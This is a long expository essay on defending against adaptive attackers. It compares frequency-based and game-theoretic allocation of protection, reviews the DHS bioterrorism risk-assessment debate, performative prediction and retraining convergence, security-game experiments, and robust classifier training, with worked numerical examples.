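Cheaper attempts would change little in the game of Samsinger and colleagues, who already assume that the cost of an attempt is close to zero. AI tools seem to most reduce the work that comes before the first attempt, such as studying the target and building the software. In the game, this preparation is an initial cost that attackers pay even if they decide not to attack, so it can't affect that decision. A real attacker can avoid most of this cost by not starting.

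Suppose, with invented figures, that an online shop screens a million voucher claims a year and a fraudster could alter 10,000 of them for an expected gain of €2 each, or €20,000 in total. If preparing the attack costs €50,000, nobody will attempt it, and the shop's audits will find no attacks however many claims it checks. If AI tools cut that cost to €5,000, the attack becomes profitable and the attack rate rises from zero to 1%, even though the shop and its filter haven't changed.

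## What it costs to be wrong about whether attackers adapt

A defender often has to choose a plan without knowing whether attackers will adapt. The defender can make two mistakes, ignoring attackers who do adapt or preparing for adaptation that doesn't happen. In simple cases, the defender can calculate the loss from each mistake and use those losses to work out how likely adaptation must be before a game-theoretic plan is the better choice.

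### Two targets and one unit of protection

Suppose a port is worth 10 and a rail depot is worth 6. The defender has one unit of protection to split between them, and the loss from an attack is the target's value times its unprotected share. In the past, 80% of attacks hit the port and 20% hit the depot.

A defender who plans on those frequencies puts all the protection on the port, because fully protecting it prevents an average loss of 8 per attack, compared with 1.2 for the depot. The average loss is then 1.2 per attack if attackers keep to their old habits, but 6 if they adapt, because they all attack the unprotected depot.

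A defender who plans for a strategic attacker makes the two targets equally attractive. If *c* is the port's share of the protection, that means 10(1 − *c*) = 6*c*, so *c* is 62.5%. The loss is then 3.75 whichever target is attacked, so it doesn't depend on whether attackers adapt.

| Plan | Port's share | Loss if attackers don't adapt | Loss if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | 100% | 1.2 | 6 |
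| Game solution | 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Let *q* be the probability that the attacker is strategic. The frequency plan's expected loss is 1.2 + 4.8*q*, which is lower than the game solution's 3.75 as long as *q* is below about 53%. So a defender who thinks adaptation is slightly less likely than not does better with the frequency plan. In this example, using the game solution against a non-strategic attacker adds 2.55 to the expected loss, slightly more than the 2.25 added by using the frequency plan against a strategic one.

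Because every quantity here is linear, no split between 62.5% and 100% has a lower expected loss than the better of the two plans. A compromise is still useful to someone who can't estimate *q*. Giving the port 82% of the protection limits the regret to about 1.2 in either case, roughly half the maximum regret of either pure plan.

The threshold depends on the values and on the attack record. If the port is worth *v<sub>P</sub>*, the depot is worth *v<sub>D</sub>*, and a fraction *f* of past attacks hit the port, the frequency plan is better when *q* is below

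$$q^* = 1 - \frac{v_D}{f\,(v_P + v_D)}$$

This holds whenever the frequency plan protects the port, which it does if *f* is greater than *v<sub>D</sub>*/(*v<sub>P</sub>* + *v<sub>D</sub>*). With the port still worth 10, the threshold moves like this:

| Value of depot | 60% of past attacks on port | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21% | 41% | 50% |
| 6 | 38% | 53% | 61% |
| 3 | 62% | 71% | 76% |
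| 1 | 85% | 89% | 90% |

If the depot is nearly worthless, the defender loses little by leaving it undefended, so the game solution is the better choice only when adaptation is almost certain. A fairly small chance of adaptation is enough if the depot is worth almost as much as the port. The frequency plan also does better when attacks are concentrated on one target, but the record may be too short to show how concentrated they are. Eight port attacks out of ten are compatible with an underlying frequency anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the probability of adaptation above which the game solution is better could be between 16% and 62%.

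### Why the two plans differ

The contrast between concentrating and spreading a resource is general. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how best to divide a limited resource among many sites when each unit used at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to put the resource where it has the most impact, whereas the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

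Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, restate the strategic solution as a short rule. If an undefended site *i* would suffer damage *b<sub>i</sub>*, and each unit of resource reduces that by *a<sub>i</sub>*, the site gets

$$x_i = \frac{\max(b_i - \theta,\,0)}{a_i}$$

where the defender chooses θ so that the *x<sub>i</sub>* add up to the budget. Every defended site ends up with the same remaining damage θ, and sites that would suffer less than θ anyway get nothing. For the port and the depot, θ comes to 3.75. Against chance, by contrast, a defender with one kind of resource need never leave more than one site partly protected.

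Governments often divide money in proportion to value, and the 2009 paper shows that neither solution does this. In the example, the game solution gives the port 62.5%, but this only happens to match the port's share of the total value. If a warehouse worth 4 is added, the game solution gives 61% to the port, 35% to the depot and 3% to the warehouse, with a worst loss of 3.87. Proportional division gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, and a strategic attacker could then cause a loss of 5 at the port.

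The strategic solution lets a defender with a single resource build in stages as the budget grows, because a larger budget never requires taking protection away from a site. The 2012 paper shows by example that this can fail with two resources.

The same split appears in layered defences, such as a fence, a locked door and a guard. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems* (2025), which uses data on school shootings, finds that a defender facing chance threats should favour the outer layers, while one facing a strategic attacker should divide resources so that the attacker has no preference among the layers.

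### The case for assuming strategy

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, turned the bet into a model and came down firmly on the side of game theory. A government divides a budget among targets. With probability *q* the terrorist is strategic, sees the division, and attacks wherever the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise he attacks target *i* with a fixed probability *h<sub>i</sub>* that the government knows. If target *i* has value *x<sub>i</sub>* and receives *c<sub>i</sub>*, the expected loss from one attack is

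$$L = q\,\max_i\left(e^{-k c_i}x_i\right) + (1-q)\sum_i h_i\,e^{-k c_i}x_i$$

The exponential term is the chance that an attack succeeds. Each extra million spent on protection reduces that chance by the same proportion, so protection has diminishing returns. *k* measures how effective the spending is.

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium and give an algorithm that finds it. The best division of the budget doesn't depend on the total probability of an attack. That probability does affect whether protection is worth buying, as in the break-even formula for robust models. A larger budget or more effective protection lowers the loss.

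Their last theorem compares two governments with false beliefs: one always believes the terrorist is strategic, and the other always believes he is not. The first does at least as well as the second exactly when the probability of a non-strategic terrorist is no higher than a threshold *T*. In the notation of the port example, *T* is 1 − *q*\*.

To estimate *T*, they used expected property losses for 47 US urban areas, from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno, and a budget of $675 million, the amount the government gave these areas in security grants in 2004. They assumed the non-strategic terrorist was equally likely to hit any of the *N* most valuable areas. Across four values of *N* and three of *k*, *T* was never below 0.73. When they varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, *T* stayed above 0.58. They conclude that a government with no idea which kind of terrorist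 it faces should strictly prefer the game model.

In the case with the lowest threshold, the non-strategic terrorist picks New York or Chicago with equal probability, and every $69 million spent on a city halves an attack's chance of success. A government that assumes fixed attack frequencies spends about $400 million on New York, $273 million on Chicago and nothing elsewhere. It loses $7.5 million per attack if it is right, but $57 million if the terrorist is strategic and attacks undefended San Francisco. The game-theoretic plan defends six cities and loses $20.9 million either way, so it is better once the chance of a strategic terrorist exceeds 27%. Knowing that chance exactly would help little, because at even odds the best possible plan would still lose $20.5 million.

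In the port example, *T* is only 0.47. At even odds, the frequency plan has an expected loss of 3.6 and the game solution 3.75, so the advice for a defender who has no idea whether the attacker adapts is wrong there. Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that *T* can fall below one half in what they call extreme cases, but two targets worth 10 and 6 are not extreme. The difference is that protection has a linear effect in the port example.

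Suppose instead that protection of the port and the depot has diminishing returns. Spending the whole budget on one target lets 15% of attacks on it succeed, and spending half lets 39% succeed. The frequency plan still puts everything on the port, and its expected loss is 2.4 if attackers don't adapt and 6 if they do. The game solution's expected loss is now only 3. The threshold drops from 53% to 17%, and *T* rises to 0.83. A larger budget leaves the threshold at 17%, and a smaller one raises it to at most 37.5%. A compromise can now also do better than either plan. When *q* is 17%, giving the port 82% of the budget has an expected loss of 2.83, compared with 3 for either the frequency plan or the game solution.

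With diminishing returns, the first money spent at the depot does a lot of good and the last money spent at the port does very little, so moving some from the port to the depot in case attackers adapt gives up little protection. A second camera usually adds less than the first, and in that case Shan and Zhuang's preference for the game model is sound. Opening twice as many randomly chosen containers, however, finds roughly twice as many bombs. Returns there are close to linear, so the choice of model depends on how likely attackers are to adapt. A defender should therefore find out how protection changes with spending before arguing about how attackers think.

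Their numerical results favor game theory slightly more than the range of thresholds suggests. In three of the twelve cases, the non-strategic terrorist attacks all 47 areas with equal probability. With exponential returns, both beliefs then lead to the same allocation, so the game-theoretic plan cannot do worse. The results also assume that the terrorist values each area as the government does, and they leave out deterrence.

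The actual 2004 grants fit neither plan. New York accounted for 52% of the estimated losses but received 7% of the money, while Fresno received $7 million. Shan and Zhuang take their results as support for critics who said the government neglected the most valuable targets.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by the risk of their use in an attack. It used probabilistic risk analysis, a method with roots in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and agent, to the casualties. Experts put a probability on each branch, including those that represented the terrorists' own choices.

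DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's committee reported in 2008 that treating terrorists' decisions purely as random variables was a fundamental problem. In decisions this complex, it wrote, the chance that terrorists pick a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults, and described three alternatives:

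- a decision model that treats the terrorist's steps as choices and the rest as uncertain events;
- a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investment made available;
- a game-theoretic model with randomised consequences.

Five members of the committee put the criticism more plainly in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They say the method would have dismissed the September 11 attacks. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is not their best argument, because any fully specified attack is improbable beforehand, even to someone who models terrorists well,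 and a risk analysis is supposed to add up all the scenarios. The more serious problem is that fixed probabilities don't change when the government changes its defences, although the assessment was meant to guide those changes.

In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' aims and decisions, so their figures already allowed for an intelligent adversary. By its account, a member of the committee had conceded at a meeting in 2007 that this was possible. DHS also objected to the alternatives. Two of them assume that terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm, but the US government could not always predict this itself after a decade of work on such models. DHS argued that a model should instead use the harm that terrorists expect to cause, which would require data nobody has.

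This second objection is a good one against forecasts from such models, but a weaker one against plans based on them. With 62.5% protection at the port, the loss is 3.75 whatever the attackers believe and whichever target they prefer. A defender who plans for a better-informed attacker than the real one may pay for protection they didn't need, but the guarantee still holds.

DHS also reported that a simpler parallel analysis confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings, which is some evidence that they didn't depend on the details of the event tree. But both analyses were the department's own, and neither ranking shows what terrorists would do after the government stockpiled a vaccine against the top-ranked agent. An analyst may well have allowed for terrorists' intelligence in the figure for today's defences, but to compare ten possible defences, the department would need a separate figure for each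 agent under each defence, or 280 in all.

DHS attached to its reply a letter from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled other specialists and reviewed the literature. DHS took the results to show that using probabilities as inputs was at worst a matter of scientific debate. In 2010 Ezell and von Winterfeldt published a fuller defence with three colleagues. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also wrote that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems.

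Gerald Brown, who had sat on the council's committee, responded with Louis Anthony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They argue that the relevant knowledge is the attacker's. They imagine a terrorist who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks and always picks the middle one, assuming the defender is ready for the top two and the bottom two won't work. The attacks ranked as most likely will never happen, however expert the ranking. Another terrorist, unsure what would succeed, picks whatever the defender rates most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would predict his choice as accurately as an expert one.

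Their main numerical example doesn't depend on a leaked ranking. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. An analyst who expects the terrorist to choose B defends only against B, which saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the terrorist can first find out whether B will work, and turns to A if it won't, defending against both plans saves more, 576,000 lives on average.

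The example is less damaging to probabilistic analysis than it looks. The defences reduce deaths but not the chance of success, which is all this terrorist cares about. He would do the same whatever the defender did, so he is a non-strategic threat. An expert who put the chance of plan A at 40% would have reached the right decision with an ordinary event tree. And if the terrorist can't learn much in advance, as Brown and Cox point out, defending only against B is correct, because it saves 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for the split. By these figures, splitting is better only if the chance that the terrorist can do the decisive research is above 62.5%.

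A further, stronger example does involve adaptation. In an invented record of about 2,100 attacks, type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, so a defender would strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers nearly always used A, and ordinary attackers nearly always used B. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A, so driving attackers from A to B would roughly double their success rate. The figure for elite attackers using B comes from just 11 attempts, but a real record could contain the same reversal, and a defender could not detect it from the combined totals.

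Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows. If the defender of the port and the depot knows nothing about the attackers, that defence is the game solution. A defender who is certain that at least half of all attacks will be on the port, whatever the defence, should put all the defence there and will lose at most 3 on average. So choosing a defence this way doesn't make evidence about attackers unnecessary.

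Later work has tried to keep what both sides got right. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) presents adversarial risk analysis as an answer to the weaknesses of both game theory and conventional risk analysis. The method allows for a non-strategic attacker, so a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is strategic can give the non-strategic case a weight of 1 − *q*, and then faces the original bet again.

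### When attacks behave like a non-strategic threat

A defender can sometimes justify a low *q* without modelling how attackers reason. To adapt, attackers must find out that the defence has changed, be able to do something else, and gain from doing it. If any of these conditions is not met, attacks will continue much as before.

A secret defence also has to be hard to predict, or attackers can work it out without seeing it. In the 2012 game of Golany and colleagues, the attacker can't see the defender's allocation, but the defender should still spread resources because a clever attacker can deduce where they will be. Anyone who knows that the port took 80% of past attacks, and that the defender bases the plan on past attacks, can guess that the depot is undefended.

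Attackers can also learn by trying, but this takes time, which helps the defender. Suppose attacks come at a steady rate and the defender reviews the protection once a year. The frequency plan loses 1.2 per attack until attackers discover the unprotected depot, and 6 per attack afterwards. Over the year, it loses less than the game solution if the discovery takes more than about five and a half months. A defender who can move protection every month could reasonably plan on frequencies against attackers who need a season to notice, provided that the moves don't follow a pattern the attackers can learn.

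Some attackers know that the defence has changed but can't do anything about it. A group that has spent two years learning to grow one pathogen won't readily switch to another because of a new vaccine, though it can still choose a different city. A dishonest clerk with access to one account system can't move to another without a password. Reinhardt (2016), in *Modeling Adversaries and Strategic Stability*, distinguishes the chance that someone in a crowd will do something from the chance that a particular person will. For a crowd of attackers, *q* becomes the share of attacks that come from people able to switch. In the port example, the frequency plan is still better while that share is below 53%. The share can rise even if no individual changes, because an unprotected target may attract new people.

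Switching may also be possible but expensive, in which case neither pure plan is best. Suppose preparing for a target other than the usual one costs an attacker 3, in the same units as the damage. Attackers who are used to the port will stay there as long as the depot offers less than 3 more. The defender can therefore raise the port's protection to just under 81%, for an average loss of about 2.5. The loss would be 3.75 under the game solution, and 6 under full protection of the port, which would send everyone to the depot. The defender needs to know the switching cost fairly well, because going slightly over 81% nearly doubles the loss.

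Finally, attackers may have nothing to gain elsewhere. *A game-theoretic approach to assess adversarial risks* (Meng, Wiens and Schultmann, 2014) describes two kinds of terrorist who might attack a railway station. One wants to damage the state but needs public support, so killing passengers would set him back. If guards make the building and its control systems unattractive, he gives up. The other wants as many deaths as possible, so guarding the building doesn't stop him from attacking the rush-hour crowd, which is his best option anyway. A defender who claims that attackers won't move to another target therefore needs to know what they want.

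Meng and colleagues also observe that attackers will often be attracted to the same places they hit in the past, so statistical and game-theoretic forecasts often agree. They don't say how often, and the agreement can be relied on only while the defence stays the same. If the port has had 62.5% of the protection for years, a strategic attacker has had no reason to prefer either target, and may have gone to the port 80% of the time out of convenience. His record, like fraud records from a single unchanging filter, would not show that he would go to the depot once the defender moved its guards to the port.

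## Substitutes for an adversary model

A defender who can't tell from past attacks whether attackers will respond to the guards may still manage without an adversary model. They can retrain on new data often enough to keep up, choose protection that limits the damage from many kinds of behaviour, or put obstacles in front of the classifier. These substitutes also require assumptions about attackers, but usually fewer than an adversary model does.

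### When retraining settles down

If a new filter changes the fraud only a little, the next filter needs only a small correction, and the one after that a smaller one still. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, made this precise for any prediction that influences what it predicts. Let θ be the model's settings, *D*(θ) the distribution of cases that arrive while that model is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) the model's loss on a case *z*. Each retraining picks the settings that would have done best on the cases that arrived under the previous model:

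$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The result depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the cases move when the model changes. For any two models θ and θ′,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

where *W*<sub>1</sub> is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the cases change. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply as the settings move away from the best ones.

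If the model changes by one unit, the cases move by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best settings by at most εβ/γ. Each correction is therefore smaller than the last, and retraining converges to a single stable model, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if ε is any larger, or if the loss isn't smooth or strongly convex. A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to neural networks by letting the cases depend on the network's predictions instead of its settings.

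Suppose fraudsters disguise a theft by first making some harmless purchases with the stolen card, and the filter has to estimate how many. They make one on average if the filter expects none, and ε more for each one it expects. With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, and retraining follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

The filter's estimate starts at 0. With ε = 0.5, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. With ε = 1.2, it goes to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and grows without limit, so the filter never catches up even though every retraining fits the latest fraud exactly.

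A stable model is the best one for the cases it brings about, but a different model might bring about easier cases. Retraining can't find that model, because it takes the latest fraud as given. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model θ<sub>S</sub> and the optimum θ<sub>O</sub> can't be too far apart:

$$\lVert\theta_O-\theta_S\rVert \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

Here *L* is the most the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. When people alter their data to get a better result from a classifier, the optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium, so the bound limits how far retraining can end up from that equilibrium.

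The two models are the same in the example of the harmless purchases, but they differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, where a coin's bias shifts towards whatever the model forecasts. Suppose that without a forecast the coin would land heads 70% of the time on one kind of toss and 30% on another, and that ε is 0.2. Retraining settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, but the best forecasts are 83% and 17%, because forecasts further from 50% make the coin more predictable. The gap is about 8 percentage points, while the bound would have allowed 40, so the bound can be very loose.

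### A small ε is a claim about attackers

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who alter their records to look more creditworthy. Changing a record by an amount *s* imposes a burden of *s*²/2ε on the applicant, so halving the burden of every alteration doubles ε. A bank that relies on retraining because ε is small is therefore claiming that altering records is burdensome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response, whereas other approaches describe people's goals. Assuming a smooth response takes less information than building an adversary model, but it is still an empirical claim.

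It is also hard to confirm. A bank that deploys two filters and measures how far the fraud moved has found only a lower limit on ε, because another pair of filters might cause a larger shift. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is false when attackers improve with practice.

Some attackers switch abruptly, and no finite ε describes them. If the defender of the port and the depot puts all the protection on whichever target the latest attacks favour, strategic attackers hit the depot one year for a loss of 6 and the port the next for a loss of 10. The average loss is 8, compared with 3.75 for the game solution. Pooling all past years lowers the average only to 7.5. Moving protection slowly works much better. Without modelling the attackers, a defender who starts with all the protection on the port and at each review moves two percentage points towards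 the target hit last gets close to the game solution after 19 reviews. The loss then stays below 3.9.

Retraining converges more easily when only some of the cases react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes that a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, and shows that the convergence condition then weakens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). In the example with ε = 1.2, retraining converges if more than a sixth of the fraudsters ignore the filter. If 90% ignore it, the estimate settles at about 1.14.

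Honest customers don't react to a fraud filter, and they make up most of the data, so retraining on all payments may well converge. But if the loss counts a missed fraud like any other error, retraining can settle on a filter that misses most of the fraud. Counting missed frauds 100 times as heavily would correct this, but it can raise β and *L* up to a hundredfold, which makes the guarantee much harder to obtain.

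A defender can check the record of past retrainings to see whether retraining is converging. In the example, the corrections shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 when ε is 0.5, and grow from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44 when ε is 1.2. Real corrections are noisier, but if they don't shrink over several rounds, or if they keep reversing direction, retraining isn't converging. The defender then needs to know whether attackers are the cause.

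### Telling adversarial drift from ordinary drift

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of deploying a model from the effect of replacing it with a retrained version. Both are causal effects, so an experiment is the best way to measure them.

Suppose a bank puts a new filter on a random half of its cards and keeps the old filter on the rest. At first, the new filter misses 12 frauds per 100,000 payments and the old one misses 20. Eight weeks later, the new filter misses 21 and the old one 24. Seasonal shopping and new payment apps affect both halves, and they seem to have raised the old filter's misses by a fifth. The same rise would take the new filter from 12 to about 14, so roughly 7 of its 9 extra misses come from fraudsters adapting to it.

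This comparison fails if fraudsters who run into the new filter switch to cards under the old one. The old filter's misses then rise too, and the bank mistakes some of the adaptation for ordinary drift. The bank can reduce this problem by splitting its customers along lines that fraudsters can't easily cross, such as countries.

Without an experiment, the defender has to infer adaptation from timing and from whose behavior changed. An attack is probably an adaptation if it appears soon after the defender blocks another, while honest users behave as before. In a post about fighting spam, Facebook (2012) described how spammers suddenly switched to malicious browser extensions just after it blocked "self-XSS", which tricks people into running malicious code in their own browsers. The spammers also tended to start on Friday nights, when fewer of Facebook's staff were at work. The evidence for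 adaptation is stronger if the defender can safely lift the block for a few users and the old attack returns.

Not every failure in a security system is adversarial. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the paper attributes most of the failures to "natural" changes that developers couldn't have predicted. But novelty alone doesn't show why a page changed, because a phisher who designs a new kind of page after the detector blocks the old kind also produces something unlike the training data.

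### Limiting the damage from attackers' mistakes

Retraining needs time and examples of attacks. A defender who has neither can choose a plan that works reasonably well against many kinds of attacker behaviour. Security-game researchers have compared such plans directly with plans based on a model of how people choose.

A plan made for a perfectly rational attacker may leave the defender badly exposed if the attacker makes a mistake and picks another target. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, designed a method called MATCH that limits this exposure without predicting mistakes. Let *V* be the defender's expected result if the attacker picks his best target, *V<sub>j</sub>* the result if he picks target *j*, and *m<sub>j</sub>* what that mistake costs him. MATCH finds the guard schedule with the highest *V* for which

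$$V - V_j \le b\,m_j$$

at every target that isn't fully guarded. With *b* = 1, the setting they used, a mistake never costs the defender more than it costs the attacker. With *b* = 0, the method gives the best worst-case result, and with a very large *b* it gives the standard Stackelberg solution. MATCH still needs to know what the attacker stands to gain and lose at each target. It leaves out only the account of how he chooses.

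Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on 363 people, who played 8,823 rounds of the game with eight gates and three guards. MATCH did at least as well as a plan based on quantal response in more than 90% of 104 payoff settings, so modelling attackers' choices seemed to bring no benefit.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered with a better behavioural model. They kept the quantal response formula but replaced the attacker's expected value with a simple weighted sum:

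$$U_j = -9.85\,x_j + 0.37\,R_j + 0.15\,P_j$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the chance that target *j* is guarded, *R<sub>j</sub>* is the attacker's reward if it isn't, and *P<sub>j</sub>* is his penalty, a negative number, if it is. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The weights came from 33 people playing ten games. Across 100 other settings, the predicted choices were statistically compatible with players' actual choices 51% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

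They called the resulting planning method SU-BRQR and compared it with MATCH and other methods in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. They used 22 payoff settings, chosen so that the methods would produce different plans. The players were paid online workers, except for 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The table shows the number of settings in which one method did significantly better for the defender.

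| Players and game | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The behavioural model did best when the players and the game were similar to those that supplied its data. SU-BRQR, with weights learned from online workers, had the higher average against the experts in only 11 of the 22 settings. In the larger game, it regained most of its lead after Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weights from 388 observed choices. They had too little access to the experts to re-estimate the weights for them.

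They also gave MATCH some of the same information. One version measured the attacker's mistakes with the weighted sum, another used the behavioural model to choose *b*, and a third did both. SU-BRQR's lead fell from 13–1 to 8–2 against each of the first two and to 5–3 against the third. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from knowledge of how people choose, which a robust method can also use.

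Assuming a perfectly rational attacker worked much worse than either approach. Against the experts, SU-BRQR beat the plan designed for such an attacker in all 22 settings, and significantly in 19, even though the experts played more rationally than the online workers.

A defender with a few hundred recorded choices by similar attackers should therefore prefer the behavioural model, while one without such data loses little by using MATCH. Few defenders have such records, though wildlife rangers who log poaching may. The players also saw every reward and the probability of a guard at each target on the screen. MATCH can fail if the defender misjudges how much attackers value each target, because its limit on losses depends on those values. Repeated attacks on targets that should be unattractive are a warning sign that the defender's estimates are wrong.

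### What worst-case training gives up

Robust training of a classifier assumes even less, because it defends against every error an attacker could cause by altering the input within a set limit. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured the disadvantage of this approach when attackers want only some of those errors. Someone who tampers with a stop sign may gain a lot if a car reads it as "yield" and nothing if the car reads it as a different kind of stop sign.

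The image classifiers in these experiments were trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures that Samsinger and colleagues also used. An ordinary model was right on 93.1% of unaltered pictures, and a robust one on 79.8%. The robust model's accuracy fell to 45.5% under worst-case attack, but averaged 69.9% against simulated attackers who wanted each class mistaken for one particular other class. Training against that attacker's actual goal added 6 to 10 points on average, depending on how hard the attacker was to stop.

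A defender rarely knows the attacker's exact goal, so the experiments also covered a defender with vaguer knowledge. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and this defender knows only that the attacker wants an animal mistaken for a vehicle or the reverse.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attacker with the expected goal | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
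| For the expected goal | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Worst-case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

If all errors are equally bad, these figures imply that worst-case training beats ordinary training against such attackers once more than about 16% of the pictures are attacks. Training for the expected goal beats ordinary training once attacks exceed about 10%. Knowing something about what attackers want therefore makes robust training worthwhile at a lower attack rate, but 10% is still high for most systems.

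The defender can also be wrong about the attacker's goal. If the attacker will accept any error, the model trained for the expected goal does 12.1 points worse than the one with worst-case training. On attacked pictures alone, the defender needs to be about 67% sure of the goal before training for it is better than worst-case training. The benefit was also smaller against harder attackers. When the attacker wanted one animal mistaken for another, or one vehicle for another, training for that goal gained 2.9 points on attacked pictures but lost 0.9 on unaltered ones.

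Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest hedging by training partly against other goals. This reduces the loss from a wrong guess, but it still did worse than worst-case training against the worst possible mismatch. All the attackers were simulated and pursued their goals perfectly.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) uses a partial model of the attacker. The defender lists several types of attacker, what each would gain from each attack, and how likely each type is, but doesn't have to predict which attack anyone will choose. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so the best defence minimises the average loss over these types when each makes its most damaging attack. This defence randomises how strict the filter is, so that attackers can't find a threshold and stay just below it. But the game fixes in advance how much of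 the activity is attacks, so it can't be used to test whether a better filter would deter them.

Worst-case training can also defend against the wrong attacks. A gradient shows which small change to an input would do most to fool a model, and laboratory attacks usually rely on it. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of gradient-based attacks among the phishing pages they examined. Some pages got past the detector with simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise judges that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources for the benefit they bring. An attacker who uses AI agents to rebuild a malicious program until it evades detection doesn't need gradients either. A company should suspect that it has chosen the wrong protection if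 the attacks that succeed look nothing like those it trained against.

### Safeguards outside the model

Some safeguards can stop many attacks before the classifier's robustness matters. Raff and colleagues recommend several, which they expect to reduce the attack rate at a lower cost than robust training.

A company can sign its training data to protect it against poisoning. When someone labels a picture, software uses a secret key to compute a code from the picture and its label. If anyone later changes either one, the code no longer matches. An attacker then has to alter the picture before it gets a label, or get a job as a labeller and avoid detection. Both routes affect only new data, so the company can go back to an earlier version. A signature doesn't show that the original label was right, so it also helps to have several people label the same picture.

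To make evasion harder, a company can require a payment card or a verified account before anyone can use the model. It can also limit the number of queries, which slows down attackers who need many attempts. Handwritten rules can block a case regardless of the model's output. Retraining can also help, because an attack built against last quarter's model may not work on the new one. All of these measures make the service less convenient for honest users or create work for the people who run it.

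To use identity checks and query limits, a defender has to assume only that attackers care about cost. Suppose a fake account costs a spammer €0.10 to create. If half of the accounts survive the checks, each usable one costs €0.20. If only 1% survive, each costs €10, which is more than most spam is worth. The defender needs a rough idea of what an account is worth to an attacker, but doesn't need to know which accounts the spammer will try next. Anthropic's identity checks didn't stop competitors from opening about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, presumably because the answers they wanted were worth far more than the accounts cost.

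### Facebook's layered filters

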